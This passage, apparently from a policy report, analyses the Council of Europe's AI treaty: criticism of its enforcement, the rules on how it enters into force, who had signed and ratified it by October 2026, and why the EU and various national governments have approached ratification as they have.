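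The Convention provides for no fines, no court of its own and no international procedure for individual complaints. A claimant would have to use the country's own authorities and courts. If the country is a Council of Europe member, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg could then hear a complaint under the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Does the treaty lack teeth?

Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the civil society group ECNL, told Reuters in September 2024 that the Convention's principles and obligations were so broad and had so many caveats that they raised serious doubts about whether anyone could enforce them. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) reviewed how major international AI documents, including the Convention, deal with harm to women, and found a lack of robust enforcement mechanisms across the field.

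The text supports much of Fanucci's criticism. The duties to notify people and to test systems depend on what is "appropriate", and each government decides which effects on human rights are "significant". Most of the main duties require governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can be enough. Under paragraphs 17 to 21 of the Explanatory Report, a government can also use guidance, circulars, internal procedures or industry agreements instead of new laws. The country could therefore implement Article 16 by sending its cities a circular on risk assessment. A conscientious city would follow it, but the claimant might not be able to rely on it in court.

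The treaty is better described as weakly enforced than as voluntary, because it does contain binding duties. A government can keep its existing laws only if they give effect to the Convention, so keeping laws that left a claimant with no way to complain would breach Article 14. The duties to report and to provide independent oversight are not qualified by "as appropriate" or "seek to ensure".

Stoyanova agrees that negotiators reduced protection, but argues that general duties are not necessarily weaker than detailed ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a system used in a listed sensitive area can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The Convention has no such classification, so its general obligations apply to every AI system within its scope. The argument is less convincing for welfare fraud, because the AI Act always treats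 a system in a listed area as high-risk if it profiles people, while the Convention's own thresholds could still leave the claimant without important information.

Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, views the treaty more favourably and sees implementation and enforcement as the next critical steps. That is a fair description of how the treaty works, but the treaty leaves those steps mainly to the governments whose conduct it is supposed to control.

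Defenders can also point to the Strasbourg court, although its judgments bind only member states. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights and could not rule directly on a breach of the AI treaty. But it often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret human rights, so the AI treaty's principles could influence its judgments. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the court had not decided a case about harm from an AI system. The closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

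National courts can act sooner. In 2020, four years before the AI treaty opened for signature, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The case supports the defenders' point that existing law can stop a harmful system. It also suggests that the AI treaty could help most through records and test results, which would make such cases easier to bring.

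The drafters expected governments to make major changes to the treaty through protocols, which are separate agreements that amend or add to it. A protocol could later strengthen the treaty by giving people a right to human review or creating an international complaint procedure. But governments would have to agree to it, and in 2023 they removed the right to human review from the draft. Even a minor amendment to the Convention takes effect only after every Party has accepted it.

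## From signature to legal force: how ratification works and where it stands

None of these duties applies until the Convention enters into force, which depends on how many governments ratify it, and which ones.

### How the treaty enters into force

Under Article 30, the Convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If the fifth signatory deposited its ratification on 15 January 2027, and three of the five were member states, the three months would end on 15 April and the Convention would enter into force on 1 May. The waiting period for a signatory that ratifies later is calculated in the same way.

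By late October 2026, the EU was the only signatory to have ratified. Its ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. The fourth could be any signatory, such as Japan. A country's size makes no difference, so ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough to bring the treaty into force. It would then bind those four countries and the EU, but not the UK or the United States.

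### Choices on joining, and how to leave

When a government ratifies, it makes its private-sector declaration and can also specify, under Article 32, the territories where the treaty will apply. It can add others later. The EU named the territories where its founding treaties apply. When Ukraine signed, it declared that the Convention would not apply to land under Russian occupation until Ukraine had regained full control of it.

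Article 33 also lets federal countries join in a way that respects the division of powers between the central government and their states, provinces or cantons. The central government must itself apply the Convention. Where a matter falls under the states' authority and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government only has to inform them of the Convention's provisions, with a "favourable opinion", and encourage them to act.

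Suppose a Canadian province, rather than a city, ran the welfare-fraud system described earlier. If Canada had used the federal clause and the matter fell within the province's powers, the federal government would have to recommend the Convention's safeguards to the province. Canada would probably not breach the treaty if the province ignored them. No signatory had used the clause by 23 October 2026, but Canada, Switzerland and the United States can still do so when they ratify.

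Article 34 allows no other reservations, so a government cannot ratify the Convention while rejecting, for example, the article on remedies. Even so, the treaty itself lets governments choose how to deal with companies and whether to exempt national security.

The countries that helped negotiate the treaty can sign it at any time. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations had not signed by October 2026: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Other non-member states, such as Brazil and India, must wait until the Convention is in force and the Committee of Ministers invites them to join. Every Party must consent to the invitation, so any one of them could block it.

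A Party can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Under Article 35, the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. A new government could therefore take its country out of the Convention in less than four months.

### Signatures and ratifications so far

The Dutch government keeps a public register of treaties. Its entry for the Council of Europe convention gave the following dates on 23 October 2026:

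| Date | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | |
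| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| 15 May 2026 | | **EU ratifies** |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | |

That makes 21 signatories: 15 member states, five other countries and the EU. No later signature or ratification was known as of early December 2026. Even if four suitable signatories ratified later that month, the Convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

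### How the EU ratified, and why its members have not signed

The EU took 20 months to get from signature to ratification. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, authorised the signature on 28 August 2024, eight days before the ceremony in Vilnius. The European Commission took the next formal step on 3 June 2025, when it asked the governments, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), to approve ratification. They could do so by a qualified majority, so no single country had a veto.

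The European Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it on 15 May during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

None of the EU's 27 member countries has signed separately, although the Convention would allow it. Article 30 opens it to every Council of Europe member, and Article 27 includes a rule for Parties that belong to the EU. But EU law gives the EU the exclusive power to conclude international agreements that could affect its common rules. The Commission argued that this power applied because the Convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act, and concluded that "only the Union should become a party". Once the treaty is in force, it will still bind countries such as France and Germany, because EU law makes agreements that the EU concludes binding on its members.

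This makes the threshold in Article 30 harder to reach. If no EU country joins separately, the three member-state ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member country. If the EU could not obtain them, the Commission would propose letting its member countries join the treaty alongside it. But the Conference will settle voting in its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within 12 months after the treaty enters into force. Ratifications by EU countries under this fallback would therefore come too late to help bring the treaty into force.

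The other Parties might well object to the EU's request. If the Convention started with five Parties and each of the other four had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The Commission argues that the EU's votes should reflect its weight in the Council of Europe, where EU members hold 27 of the 46 seats.

EU law leaves national security to each member country, and the Commission's proposal said that its representatives should not discuss AI activities related to national security at the Conference. If the EU is a Party but none of its 27 member countries are, the Conference will have little opportunity to question how French or Polish intelligence agencies use AI.

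### What other governments have done

**United Kingdom.** Ministers have given no date for ratification. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked for one on 3 February 2026. *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister replied with a general statement about international co-operation. He asked again on 23 June, and Hansard records that another minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that the Convention was flexible and gave governments broad discretion, including to regulate sector by sector.

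The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a fuller explanation to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the Convention into effect but said that its broad scope required an extensive programme of work. Narayan also said that whether to extend the duties to all private companies was "still an open question". The government therefore did not seem to have decided what its private-sector declaration would say.

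The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The UK does not necessarily need an AI bill to ratify, since the Convention allows governments to rely on existing laws. But the committee found that gaps in those laws would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. If the committee is right, the UK may struggle to meet the Convention's requirements on remedies without changing the law.

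**Switzerland.** The Swiss government has a clearer plan. On 12 February 2025, six weeks before it signed, it announced in the Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) that it intended to ratify the Convention and amend Swiss law to match. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* set a target of consulting on a bill by the end of 2026, but an October 2026 page from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications schedules the consultation for spring 2027. The bill will include rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and the government also plans voluntary measures such as industry standards. Parliament will still have to pass the bill after the consultation, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

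**Norway.** No public step towards ratification has come to light since Norway signed in Vilnius.

**United States.** The Biden administration signed the Convention four months before it left office. In a British debate in March 2025, recorded in Hansard's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a speaker welcomed the American signature but added that it had come "under the previous Administration". In October 2026, 21 months into the Trump administration, the United States was still listed as a signatory and had not ratified. The listing does not show whether the administration supports the treaty. If the president submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it.

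Canada and Japan signed the convention on 11 February 2025, at a Council of Europe ceremony during the AI Action Summit in France. Neither had ratified it by 23 October 2026.

Oleksandr Borniakov, a deputy minister for digital transformation, signed the convention for Ukraine in Strasbourg, according to the Council of Europe (2025). Ukraine had not ratified it by 23 October 2026.

### A false report, and how to check the register

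In August 2025, BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, announced in an update on its website that the Convention had "crossed the ratification threshold" and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the UK, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified, but none of the four had, and France had not signed. The update appears above a largely accurate news story, Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), which may make it look more reliable. It was still on the page in March 2026.

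Under the treaty's timetable, the Convention could have entered into force on 1 November 2025 only if the fifth ratification had arrived that July. But at the British committee's hearing in February 2026, committee member Sir Desmond Swayne said that no signatory had yet ratified, and the minister did not correct him.

Official pages can also be misleading. The Commission's proposal lists Montenegro among the countries that signed in Vilnius, although Montenegro signed two months later. In June 2026, the Council of Europe's web page on the Convention listed the EU under "Parties", although the EU will be a Party only when the treaty is in force. The Dutch register puts every signatory in a column headed "Party", whether or not it has ratified.

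Readers can ignore that heading in the Dutch register and check two other columns instead. The ratification column shows who has consented to be bound, with the letter R for ratification, acceptance or approval. The entry-into-force column shows when the treaty starts to bind each of them, and it was empty in October 2026. The best place to confirm a new ratification is the official list kept by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office under treaty number 225, because governments deposit their ratifications with the organisation's Secretary General.

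### Is this unusually slow?

The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, took four years and eight months to enter into force, from its opening for signature on 28 January 1981 to 1 October 1985. By early December 2026, the AI Convention had been open for signature for two years and three months. It would match the earlier treaty's pace if it entered into force in May 2029.

Convention 108 needed ratifications from five member states, while the AI Convention needs only three. In practice, however, the EU's decision to join without its members joining individually has ruled out more than half of the Council of Europe's member states. A slow start need not prevent a treaty from spreading, since countries outside the Council of Europe later joined Convention 108 too. But a similar delay could matter more for AI. The British committee warned in September 2026 that the technology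 was developing so quickly that human rights protections "risk being left behind".
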